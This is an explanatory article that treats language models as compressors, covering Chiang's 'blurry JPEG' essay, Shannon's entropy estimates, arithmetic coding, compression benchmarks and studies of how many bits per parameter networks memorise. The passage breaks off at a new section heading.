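# Compression as an analogy for what language models learn and how they respond

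## What is being compared with compression?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. People who explain these programs to outsiders often compare them with file compression, which turns a folder of documents into a ZIP archive or a large photograph into a small JPEG. Models and compressors both exploit patterns, but writers differ on what corresponds to the original file and what corresponds to the compressed version.

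### What a language model learns

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that start out random. Large systems have billions of them. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. At each position it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually follows would have received a higher probability. Nobody enters rules of grammar or a list of facts. Developers usually then train the model on examples of helpful answers, but the comparison with compression mostly concerns pretraining.

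To write an answer, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers. In the law review article *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) stress how much this differs from a familiar database. On their account, the weights store statistical relationships from the training data, and those relationships feed a process that is often probabilistic.

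Suppose a model's training text contains thousands of lines such as "What is the capital of France? Paris" and "Japan's capital is Tokyo". A user types "I'm filling in a form and need the name of Peru's capital", a sentence that doesn't appear in the training text, and the model answers "Lima". The model has acquired a learned response regularity, meaning a recurring relation between kinds of prompt and kinds of answer that it picked up in training and applies to new prompts. In this case, it responds to requests for a country's capital, however phrased, with the name of a city. It also had to learn from the training text that Peru's capital is Lima, because examples about France and Japan don't supply that fact.

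A look-up table could not do this, because it returns an answer only for an exact match. Yetman (2025), in the philosophy paper *Representation in large language models*, illustrates the difference with two toy translators from English to French. One stores fixed pairs, cat with *chat* and kitten with *chaton*, and cannot translate "kitty". The other groups words by the letter pairs they contain. "Kitty" shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the translator puts it in the same group and returns *chaton*. Real models are far more complicated, but the toy shows how a system can respond to a new input by using features it has encountered before.

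### Lossless and lossy compression

Lossless compression encodes data so that the original can be rebuilt exactly. For example, a text file that repeats the sentence "The train is late." a thousand times has 19,000 characters, counting spaces. A much shorter file could store the sentence once with an instruction to repeat it a thousand times, and following the instruction would restore every character. ZIP and gzip, two common formats, use a more flexible version of this method. Where a stretch of text has already occurred, they store a pointer that amounts to "go back this far and copy this many characters". A file of random characters would hardly shrink, because there is nothing to point back to and no character is more common than another.

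Lossy compression saves space by discarding detail, so only an approximation of the original can be rebuilt. JPEG, standardised in 1992, is the usual example, and *The JPEG XL Image Coding System* (Sneyers, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts. The encoder cuts a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and rewrites each block as a mixture of patterns, from smooth to finely detailed. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, which permanently discards detail, and compresses the rounded numbers losslessly. The loss is visible, as blur and noise, only when the rounding is heavy.

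Allowing some loss can make files much smaller. For JPEG XL, a newer image format that supports both lossless and lossy compression, Sneyers and colleagues give typical ratios of 2:1 to 6:1 without loss and 20:1 to 50:1 with loss.

### Probability, code length and entropy

Any departure from pure chance helps a compressor, not only repetition. The example of a biased coin shows how much it helps.

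The code length of something is the number of bits (zeros and ones) that it takes to encode it. Under a probabilistic model it equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave:

code length of x = −log₂ p(x)

Likely events get short codes and unlikely events get long ones, a rule that *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) traces to the information theory Claude Shannon published in 1948. With a fair coin, heads and tails each take exactly 1 bit. With a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, heads takes about 0.15 bits and tails about 3.32.

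Entropy is the smallest average code length that any code can reach for a given source of data. For the fair coin it is 1 bit per flip. For the 90/10 coin, each outcome's cost counts in proportion to how often it turns up:

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits per flip

A thousand flips of the uneven coin therefore fit into about 470 bits on average, with every flip recoverable in its right place.

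Encoding several flips together can bring the average below one bit per flip, even though a bit is the smallest thing a file can hold. For example, a code for pairs of flips can use 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads, and 111 for two tails. None of these codes is the beginning of another, so a reader of the file can always tell where one ends. Two heads turn up 81% of the time, which brings the average down to 1.29 bits per pair, or about 0.65 per flip. Longer blocks bring the average closer to 0.47 bits per flip, and a method called arithmetic coding gets closer still.

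An encoder with the wrong probabilities pays for it. Someone who takes the 90/10 coin for a fair one will spend a full bit on every flip, more than twice what is necessary. The same holds for text, where nobody knows the true probabilities and a language model has to stand in for them. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", the word costs 0.15 bits. If another model gives it one chance in 1,024, it costs 10. The average cost per token over a text of n tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

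loss = −(1/n) × the sum of log₂ p(next token | all tokens before it)

Pretraining consists of making this number smaller. *Entropy Law* (2024) sets out the same identity. If a model's estimates replace the unknown true probabilities in the formula for the best possible code length, the result is the loss that developers already use in training. Training a model therefore shortens the codes it could give its training text, even if no one intends to compress a file with it.

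### Chiang's blurry JPEG

The comparison became widely known through a non-mathematical essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", which *The New Yorker* published on 9 February 2023.

Chiang draws on an incident with a photocopier. Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes how, in July 2013, a scan of a construction plan came out with wrong floor areas. One room was labelled as about 22 square metres, and a much larger room beside it as 14. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85. The errors came from compression, not text recognition, which was switched off. The software cut each page into small image patches, grouped the patches that looked alike, stored one patch per group and printed that patch wherever the group occurred. When a 6 was grouped with an 8, the page showed a sharp 8. The file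 format also allows a lossless mode, which stores the differences between each patch and its replacement, but the Xerox machines seem to have omitted that step. Xerox confirmed the fault in August 2013, after it had been in the software for eight years.

The case is useful to Chiang because the errors were so hard to see. Sneyers and colleagues also note, in their history of image formats, that a JPEG compressed too far looks bad, while these substitutions looked normal. Kriesel's group noticed them only because a large room was labeled with a small number.

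Chiang then asks readers to think of ChatGPT as a "blurry jpeg of all the text on the Web". In the passages that Mishra (2023) reproduces in *ChatGPT as a blurry jpeg of the web*, Chiang says that the model retains much of the web's information, but that anyone who looks for an exact sequence will find only an approximation. The blur does not show because the approximation is grammatical prose. An image program can fill in a missing point of a picture by interpolation, averaging the neighbouring points, and Chiang holds that ChatGPT does something similar between regions of text. When asked to describe a sock lost in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, it produces text that would lie between the two.

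Hallucinations are plausible but false statements that a model presents as true. In the extract in Pixel Envy's *Large Language Models Are Blurry JPEGs of the Web*, Chiang offers lossy compression as a way to understand them. On this view, they are compression artefacts caused by lost detail, like the false 8s on the scanned page. If a model retains that a biography gives a date of birth but has lost the date itself, it will fill the gap with some date.

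Chiang's most interesting argument is about why the blur impresses people. If ChatGPT were lossless, it would answer every question with a word-for-word quotation from a web page, and users would see it as a slightly better search engine. Teachers know that a student who recites has not necessarily learned anything, and they take a student's own words as a better sign. Readers judge ChatGPT the same way and credit it with understanding because it rephrases, when the rewording may show only that the original words are gone. Chiang writes that with text, "lossy compression looks smarter than lossless compression". He also cites GPT-3's failures at school arithmetic as evidence that the understanding is an illusion. According to Asia Business Daily's *SF Writer Ted Chang*, he also asks what use a blurred copy is when the original is still available.

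The essay makes two comparisons, which suggest different kinds of error. A JPEG loses fine detail inside each block, so the result is blurry. The Xerox photocopier replaced the right symbol with a wrong but definite one. Better Programming's *ChatGPT is not just lossy compression*, a critical reply, points out that JPEG does no pattern matching of the kind that caused the Xerox errors. The photocopier is the closer comparison for hallucinations, since a false date of birth is as specific as a true one.

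### Three claims that share a word

"Compression" can refer to three different things here. Chiang's essay is about what ChatGPT retains of the web. The coin arithmetic was about encoding new data using good predictions. The third is what happens to a prompt while a model processes it. A very small program can show all three.

Suppose a program watches a thousand flips of an uneven coin, counts 900 heads and stores only the number 0.9. With that number it can encode the next thousand flips exactly, in about 470 bits. It can also recover roughly how many of the first thousand flips were heads, but not when they came. If the program is then given ten flips of a fair coin and asked whether heads outnumber tails, it counts the heads and ignores their order, which doesn't affect the answer.

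**A model can compress text.** Here the model is the tool, and what gets compressed is the text someone gives it. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) states that any predictive model can be turned into a lossless compressor, and any lossless compressor into a predictive model. A model should therefore be able to compress text that wasn't in its training data, provided it predicts that text well, and the original can be recovered exactly. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) adds that a model with a lower loss on a text will encode that text in fewer bits. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports 0.85 bits per byte of Wikipedia text for compressors built on the same kind of network as current language models, compared with 2.58 for gzip and 8 for uncompressed text. A model can compress text this way even if no one can recover a sentence of its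 training text from its weights.

**Chiang claims that the weights are a compressed record of the training text.** If he is right, there should be a limit to how much a model of a given size can retain. Text that recurs often in training should be reproduced more exactly than text that appeared once. Details that follow from no pattern should be lost first, and false answers should cluster around them. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) amends Chiang's comparison to a JPEG by adding that some parts are blurrier than others and only some of the compression is lossy. Lemley and Cooper note that researchers have extracted passages of some copyrighted works word for word from some models, which would be impossible if the copy were uniformly blurred. Courts now face the question too. In 2025 a court in Munich found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while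 an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself a copy of the pictures at issue.

**Internal representations discard detail of the input.** As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, its internal states, and these may keep some features of the prompt and drop others. The original in this case is the prompt, and the training text does not come into it. The loss has an exact measure in mutual information, which Yetman defines as the entropy of one thing minus the entropy that remains once another is known:

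I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Ten flips of a fair coin have an entropy of 10 bits. Keeping only the number of heads preserves about 2.7 of those bits and discards the other 7.3, which describe the order. If wording is among the things a language model discards, the claim predicts that two wordings of the question about Peru should lead to similar internal states and the same answer. It also predicts that researchers should be able to read some features of a prompt from those states but not others. They test this with probes, small networks trained to recover a given feature from a model's internal states. Yetman cautions that although a probe's success is good evidence that the information is there, a probe may fail because it is too weak to find it.

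The three are easy to separate in principle. A model might compress new text very well even though no passage of its training text can be recovered from it, or it might keep whole books in its weights while its internal states preserve every comma of the prompt. Writers tend to conflate the three. In a single paragraph on Chiang's essay, Yetman agrees that language models resemble compressors because the best predictor of some data is also its best compressor. That is a fact about encoding data using predictions, but Yetman then concludes that compression may be how models form representations. Chiang's own question, how much of the web survives in the weights and in what condition, requires different evidence from either claim.

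## How does a language model compress text without loss?

The link between good prediction and short codes is much older than language models. Shannon worked out the mathematics in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Three years later he applied it to English, using a human reader as the predictor.

### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon's 1948 argument concerns long messages. A thousand coin flips have 2^1000 possible outcomes. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, nearly all of those sequences have far fewer than 900 heads, and together they have a negligible chance of occurring. Shannon proved that a long message of N symbols, from a source with entropy H, almost certainly has a probability close to 2^(−HN). There are about 2^(HN) such messages. Sender and receiver could in principle number them and transmit only the number, which takes HN bits, or 469 bits for the thousand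 flips. The remaining messages would need longer codes, but they are too rare to affect the average length much.

Nobody can write out such a list for English, so Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), estimated the entropy of English from how well people predict it. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would take 4.70 bits to encode. Tables of letter frequencies lower the estimate to 4.14 bits, tables of letter pairs to 3.56 and tables of triples to about 3.3. Shannon had no tables for longer sequences, so he asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, telling them the right answer after each guess. In one trial, the subject guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly, counting spaces.

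Shannon then rewrote the passage with a dash for every correct guess and the original letter for every wrong one. Although dashes replace most of the letters in this "reduced text", an identical twin of the subject could use it to recover the whole passage, because the twin would make the same guesses in the same places. Someone holding the reduced text would tell the twin which guesses were right and supply the correct letter for each wrong one. Shannon specified that the twin must be "mathematically, not just biologically identical".

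In a second version, the subject kept guessing until they hit the right letter, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. The subject guessed 79 of the 102 characters on the first try. This turned the passage into a string of numbers, mostly 1s, which takes few bits to encode for the same reason that flips of an uneven coin do. Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries roughly one bit per letter, based on experiments in which subjects knew up to 100 preceding letters.

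### Arithmetic coding

A language model can take the place of both twins, and it gives each guess a probability rather than just a rank. Arithmetic coding, which dates from 1976, makes full use of these probabilities to represent a whole message as a single number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the message is "It rained again", with each word as one token. The model assigns a probability of 1/2 to "It" as the first token, 1/4 to "rained" after "It", and 1/8 to "again" after "It rained". The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the tokens in the vocabulary, in a fixed order and in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps only the actual token's share. It then gets the model's probabilities for the next token and divides the remaining interval in the same way.

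| Token | Probability | Share of the current interval | Interval kept | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| rained | 1/4 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/4 to 3/8 | 1/8 |
| again | 1/8 | 5/8 to 3/4 | 21/64 to 22/64 | 1/64 |

The positions in the third column depend on which tokens come earlier in the vocabulary. Only the widths affect the length of the code.

Any number in the last interval identifies the message. In binary, 21/64 is 0.010101, and every number that begins with those six digits lies between 21/64 and 22/64, so the encoder sends 010101. The three tokens have code lengths of 1, 2 and 3 bits, which add up to the 6 bits sent.

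The decoder has the same model and receives 21/64. It uses the model's probabilities for the first token to divide the interval from 0 to 1 exactly as the encoder did. The number falls in the lower half, which belongs to "It", so "It" is the first token. The decoder then divides 21/64 by 1/2 to find the number's position within that half, which is 21/32, or about 0.66. It gives the model "It" and gets the probabilities for the next token. The share of "rained" runs from 0.5 to 0.75, so "rained" is the second token. The number's position within that share is (21/32 − 1/2) ÷ 1/4, which is 5/8. With "It rained" as context, 5/8 falls in the share of "again", so "again" is the third token. The decoder stops when it reaches an end-of-text token or has decoded as many tokens as a count sent in advance specifies.

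Each token in this example adds a whole number of digits, but most tokens do not. A token with a probability of 0.9 narrows the interval by a tenth, which may not determine any new digits. Ten such tokens in a row narrow it to about 0.35 of its original width and together add about 1.5 bits. Delétang and colleagues put the rounding overhead at about one bit for the entire message, however long it is.

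### Why the code length is the training loss

The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities along the way:

width = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Naming an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w bits, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. That is the same sum that the cross-entropy loss averages over the n tokens, so

code length = −log₂(width) = n × cross-entropy loss

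In the example, the loss is 2 bits per token, so three tokens take 6 bits. The identity holds for any model and any text, apart from the rounding at the end.

The same reasoning gives the price of imperfect predictions. If the text really follows probabilities P and the model uses Q, the average cost is the entropy of P plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = the sum over all outcomes of P × log₂(P / Q)

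Mistaking the 90/10 coin for a fair one adds a penalty of 0.53 bits per flip. Training can reduce a language model's penalty, but not the entropy of the text.

Comparing file sizes is enough to turn a compressor into a predictor. If adding a particular letter to a file makes the compressed version 3 bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that letter a probability of 2^−3, or 1/8. Delétang and colleagues used this rule to turn gzip into a generator. They gave it the left half of each row of pixels in a photograph and had it produce the right half, then did the same with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. Neither picture was coherent, but gzip's was much noisier, because the text or pictures a compressor generates are only as good as its implicit predictions.

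### When the two sides disagree

Shannon's condition that the twins be identical is hard to meet. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Graphics processors split the work differently from one machine to the next, so the same model can produce slightly different probabilities on two computers.

In the three-token example, the decoder ends up at 5/8, on the lower edge of the share of "again". If its copy of the model puts that edge at 0.6251 instead of 0.625, the number falls in the neighbouring share and the decoder outputs another word. The model then predicts the next token from the wrong text, and everything after that is probably wrong too. Small errors in the decoder's position also grow, because at each step it divides by the probability of the token it has just read. The error doubles with every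 bit, so after 10 bits it is about a thousand times larger.

Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, tested this on two MacBook Pro laptops with different chips. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 to compress 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short files from Jane Austen's *Emma* on one laptop, then tried to decode them on the other. Ordinary arithmetic coding recovered none of the files. Typically, the first token or two were correct and the rest was unrelated to the original. For example, an article on a Russian romance film called *Crush* turned into text about crushing machines and cement mills.

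Their remedy is to make the encoder and decoder round to the same probabilities. The method writes each token as a fixed string of bits, uses the model to calculate the probability that each bit is a 1, and replaces that probability with the centre of the bin it falls in. The most tolerant setting has only four bins, so 0.482 becomes 0.375. The two machines could place a value near a border in different bins, so the encoder adds a helper bit that tells the decoder when to use the border value instead. For example, 0.507 becomes 0.5. If the two machines' probabilities differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, the decoder is certain to recover the text.

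The laptops still failed on every file with a tolerance of 0.001, but succeeded on every file with 0.01. Some differences between the laptops may exceed even 0.01, so the guarantee did not strictly apply. The larger tolerance also made compression worse. On a sample of Wikipedia, Llama's compressed text grew from 7.8% of the original size to 24.9%. A sophisticated predictor gets most of its advantage from probabilities very close to 0 or 1, and coarse rounding removes much of that advantage.

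### How small the files get

The best-known measurements come from Delétang and colleagues, who in 2023 compared language models with standard compressors on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The language models were Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 2 and some very small networks that the team trained on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. The figures are compressed sizes as a percentage of the original.

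| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7-Zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small network, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
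| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Leaving the last column aside, Chinchilla wins everywhere, even though the comparison handicaps it. The language models had to work on separate pieces of 2,048 bytes, while the standard compressors could look back over far more of the file. When gzip had to work on the same pieces, its rate on text worsened to 48.1%. (The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla even lower rates, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, which don't match its own table.)

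The results for images and speech are surprising because Chinchilla trained on text. Delétang and colleagues think it unlikely that its training data included encoded pictures or recordings. They attribute the results to the model adapting within each piece. As it processes more of a row of pixels, it predicts the next ones better, with no change to its weights, so the compression rate improves over the length of the piece. The small network, which had learned only the statistics of Wikipedia, could not adapt this way. It assigned such low probabilities to what came next in a picture that the "compressed" file was more than twice the size of the original. As expected, no compressor made random data smaller.

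More recent models do a little better on text. In Adler and Tang's tests on a single machine, Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, compressed a Wikipedia sample to 7.8%, compared with 46% for gzip and 36% for cmix, one of the strongest conventional programs. Llama compressed *Emma* to 6.1%. These comparisons somewhat overstate the language model's advantage. Adler and Tang cut the novels into 5-kilobyte files, which leaves a conventional compressor little earlier text to use. Llama had also very probably trained on *Emma*, which has been free to copy for as long as the web has existed, so the 6.1% may partly reflect memorized text.

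Specialised training improves compression further, as the formula for the penalty predicts. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) sorted conversations between users and chatbots by topic and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts an existing model, for each of ten topics. With the right adapter, Mistral 7B encoded unseen conversations at an average ratio of 0.09, against 0.18 without one. With adapters for the wrong topic, the ratio was still 0.13, presumably because chatbot conversations on different topics have much in common. The largest improvement was in conversations about code, where the ratio fell from 0.28 to 0.10. These ratios can't be compared with the percentages in the table, because Rinberg and colleagues count the original size in tokens instead of bytes. By their measure, gzip reaches only 0.77.

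Language models have not replaced ZIP because the model has to run once for every token, both to compress and to decompress, which is very slow. Both the sender and the receiver also need many gigabytes of weights.

### Counting the weights

The last column of the table counts the weights as part of the compressed file. At 2 bytes each, Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, far more than the one gigabyte of text that Delétang and colleagues were compressing. Running gzip on the weights doesn't help much; it saved under 8% on one of their smaller networks. When the weights are counted, the network with 3.2 million weights, which takes up only 6.4 megabytes, compresses best.

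At the rates in the table, Chinchilla's compressed output plus its weights would be smaller than gzip's output for more than about 580 gigabytes of text, and smaller than LZMA2's for more than about 950 gigabytes. The best model size for compression grows with the amount of text.

Whether to count the weights depends on the question. Nobody counts the gzip program as part of a ZIP file, because the recipient already has it. Two people who both have Llama on their computers can reasonably take the same view, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* argues that the cost becomes negligible once a model has compressed enough text. But someone who claims that a model has found a compact description of some data can't leave the model out of the description. Even then the size of the weights file is a crude measure, because a weight occupies 16 bits on disk however little information about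 the training text it holds. (Its capacity, in bits per parameter, is a separate quantity.)

### Training while transmitting

Prequential coding avoids sending the weights at all. Howard (1994), in *Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression*, states that the one restriction on an encoder's model is that it may use only information the decoder also has. The model can change partway through the file, so it can learn from the text that the decoder has already recovered.

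A sender and a receiver can compress text with a neural network without transmitting its weights. Both run the same training program and start from the same random weights. The sender encodes the first batch of text with the untrained model, which predicts badly, so the encoded batch takes many bits. The receiver decodes it, and both sides train on it in the same way, which leaves them with the same, slightly better weights. The sender encodes the second batch with those weights, and the process repeats until the end of the text. The receiver then has the complete text and a fully trained model. The total size of the transmission is the sum of the losses on the batches, each measured before the model trained on that batch, plus a few kilobytes for the program.

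Suppose neither side knows how uneven the coin is. Before each flip, both estimate the probability of heads as the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of flips so far plus two. The first flip takes a full bit. After one head the estimate is 2/3, and it soon settles near 0.9. If 900 of a thousand flips are heads, the total is about 474 bits, whatever order they came in. If both sides had known the probability was 0.9 from the start, the total would have been 469 bits. Counting the heads first and sending the count, which takes about 10 bits, before the flips would bring the total to about 479 bits, slightly more than learning along the way.

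The same sum works for a language model's loss curve, the graph of loss against the amount of text processed. The code length is the area under the curve. Take an invented case with round numbers, a model with a billion weights that goes once through 10 billion tokens:

- Over the first billion tokens the loss averages 6 bits per token, which makes 6 billion bits.
- Over the next 4 billion it averages 4.5 bits, which makes 18 billion.
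- Over the last 5 billion it averages 4 bits, which makes 20 billion.

The total is 44 billion bits, or 5.5 gigabytes. At about 4 bytes per token, the original text would take 40 gigabytes, so the compressed version is roughly 14% of the original size. Suppose the finished model has a loss of 3.9 bits per token on the same text. Encoding the text with that model would take 4.9 gigabytes, but the sender would also have to send the 2 gigabytes of weights, for a total of 6.9 gigabytes. The prequential code is shorter, even though it includes the bad predictions from early in training. Those predictions make it 5 billion bits longer than the finished model's encoding, not counting the weights, and this excess can serve as a measure of how much the model had to learn.

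Training software usually reports the loss curve in natural logarithms, and multiplying by 1.44 converts it to bits. The sum includes only the loss from the first pass through the text, because the receiver already has the text before any later pass.

Delétang and colleagues mention prequential coding as another way to account for a model's size, and cite earlier work in which it compressed better than sending the weights when the network was large relative to its data. They didn't use it because it takes too much computation. The receiver has to repeat the training run and match the sender's at every step, so the numerical differences that caused the failure with the two laptops would be a problem here too.

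The method gives a sense in which pretraining compresses the training text without loss, but restoring the text requires both the encoded bits and the training program. The finished weights are a by-product, and someone with only the weights could not run the process backwards to recover the training text.

### Do better compressors score better on tests?

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* tests whether models with lower loss, which compress text better, are also more capable. It covers 31 publicly available models, including the Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Qwen families. The researchers measured how many bits per character each model needed for three collections of text, each about 100 million characters or more: web pages, computer code and mathematics papers. Bits per character allow a fair comparison between models that divide text into tokens differently. The researchers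 chose the newest text available, so that few models would have trained on it. They then ran the models on 12 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, covering general knowledge, programming and mathematics.

The models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relationship was close to a straight line. The Pearson correlation, which is −1 when all the points lie on a falling line, was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each of the three areas. The average scores were typically about 3 percentage points off the line, which is not much more than rewording the questions can change them.

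The correlation depends on the choice of text. It was clearly weaker when the researchers compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages, or general knowledge scores with compression of code. They left the three Qwen models out of the mathematics calculation. Those models scored higher than their compression would suggest, and a separate check indicated that they had trained on some of the test questions. That is a reasonable ground for excluding them, but removing outliers also makes the correlation look stronger.

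The overall figure is based on at most 19 of the 31 models, because the other 12 specialise in code or mathematics and were tested only in their own area. Seven of the 19 are versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which share much of their design and can hardly count as independent cases.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* calls the relationship a "universal principle", which is more than a correlation across models can establish. Larger models that train longer on more text tend to predict better and to answer more questions correctly. The extra scale could produce both improvements without either causing the other. The linear fit also doesn't predict how well a model will answer questions if it reaches a low code length by training on one kind of text. Delétang and colleagues report that a network with 38 million weights, trained only on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, compressed a larger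 sample of Wikipedia to 6.4% of its original size. That beats Chinchilla's 8.3% with less than a thousandth of the weights. The small network had trained on a tenth of the sample, but even if it had won without that advantage, nobody would expect it to outscore Chinchilla at mathematics.

The correlation also applies only to models that have just been pretrained. The researchers left out models that developers had further trained on questions and answers, because those models no longer predict arbitrary text. That further training can make a model more useful to its users but worse at compressing a web page.

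## What do the weights keep of the training text, and what do they lose?

No one can run the training backwards from the finished weights alone, but the weights may still hold a good deal of the training text. The amount is hard to measure because a model that correctly completes a sentence from its training text may have stored that sentence, or may just be good at predicting sentences of that kind.

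### Separating memory from prediction

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) consider a training text that contains the question "What is 2^100?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that answers correctly may have memorised the digits or may have learned to multiply. They also point out that users can prompt a model to produce almost any string, so producing a passage doesn't prove that the model stored it.

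Their definition compares two code lengths for a piece of text x. One uses only a reference model, which stands for what there is to learn about text of this kind in general. The other uses the trained model as well:

memorised information = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and trained model)

H is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of the shortest program that outputs x given whatever follows the bar. Nobody can compute this length in general, so Morris and colleagues use the code length from arithmetic coding instead. For the second term, they use the shorter of the two models' codes.

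Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Nadia's locker is number 4071". If the reference model needs 45 bits to encode it and the trained model needs 5, the trained model has memorised 40 bits. For "The capital of France is Paris", both models might need 12 bits, so the trained model has memorised zero bits, even if the sentence appeared in the training text a thousand times. This measure of memorisation depends on the choice of reference model, and a widely known fact counts as generalisation because the reference model has also learned it.

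Morris and colleagues trained networks on data with no patterns to generalise from, to find the most a model can memorise. Each sequence had 64 tokens, picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to encode, so a sequence takes 704. No reference model can shorten such a sequence, so any reduction in its length must come from memorisation. The networks followed the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and had between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters (weights).

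The networks memorised small datasets completely, but on larger datasets the amount they memorised levelled off. For example, a network with 6.86 million parameters stopped at 25.1 million bits, the content of about 35,700 sequences. The sixteen network shapes averaged 3.51 bits per parameter, and a line fitted to the results gives the paper's headline figure of about 3.6. These measurements give only a lower limit on capacity, since the training algorithm may miss weights that would store more.

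Those networks stored each parameter as a 16-bit number. With 32-bit numbers, the average rose only to 3.83 bits per parameter, so doubling the storage space let the networks hold 9% more information. Evidently, most of the extra bits store nothing about the training data.

### Why other estimates are lower

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier found that networks store about 2 bits per parameter. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun. Because the facts were random, a model could not infer them from any pattern. They come to 47.6 bits per person, including 16 for the birth date. The networks trained on short English biographies that stated the facts in varying words and order. They reached that figure after 1,000 exposures to each fact, whatever their depth or width.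 At that rate, one person's facts take up about 24 parameters, not counting the name. After 100 exposures, the networks held about 1 bit per parameter.

The two measures probably differ because they count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li add up the loss only on tokens that state a name or a fact, so a phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance from" adds nothing to their total, although the network uses some of its parameters to learn it. In the experiment with random tokens, every bit saved counts. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's results supports this explanation. When each person had a single fixed biography instead of many differently worded ones, the measured capacity fell slightly, and they attribute this to networks wasting capacity on sentence structure.

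Allen-Zhu and Li measured the figure of 2 bits per parameter on networks trained with 16-bit numbers. They then tested quantisation, which means rounding a trained model's parameters so that each takes fewer bits. Rounding to 8 bits made almost no difference, and rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to describe the 2-bit figure as an estimate made through quantisation.

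Two papers from 2026 report still lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy used random strings of 100 zeros and ones and found between 0.5 and 1 bits per parameter. They gave a string full credit if the network predicted at least 90% of it correctly and none otherwise, which is a cruder measure than code length.

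Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They trained networks on random three-part facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France) until the networks got every one right, showing them each fact up to 40,000 times and searching for good training settings much more thoroughly than earlier studies had. The number of facts a network could learn grew exponentially with its width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. They argue that earlier studies found proportional growth because those studies trained their networks too briefly and tuned them too little.

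But this result leaves out the embedding table, where a network stores one such list for every token in its vocabulary. The largest experiment used 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits, and the network had only 4,617 parameters outside the table. Storing everything in those parameters would take about 150 bits each, far more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be in the table. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, they get between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets, with signs of levelling off. This is very close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

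| Study | What the network had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.51 with 16-bit numbers, 3.83 with 32-bit |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Random facts in English biographies | 2 after 1,000 exposures, 1 after 100 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random three-part facts | 2.04 to 2.19, larger datasets |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
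| Nguyen and colleagues | Random strings of zeros and ones | 0.5 to 1 |

The estimates vary about sevenfold, depending on the data, the training and the definition of success. All come from networks far smaller than commercial models. They are most useful as order-of-magnitude guides.

### Two thousandths of a bit per token

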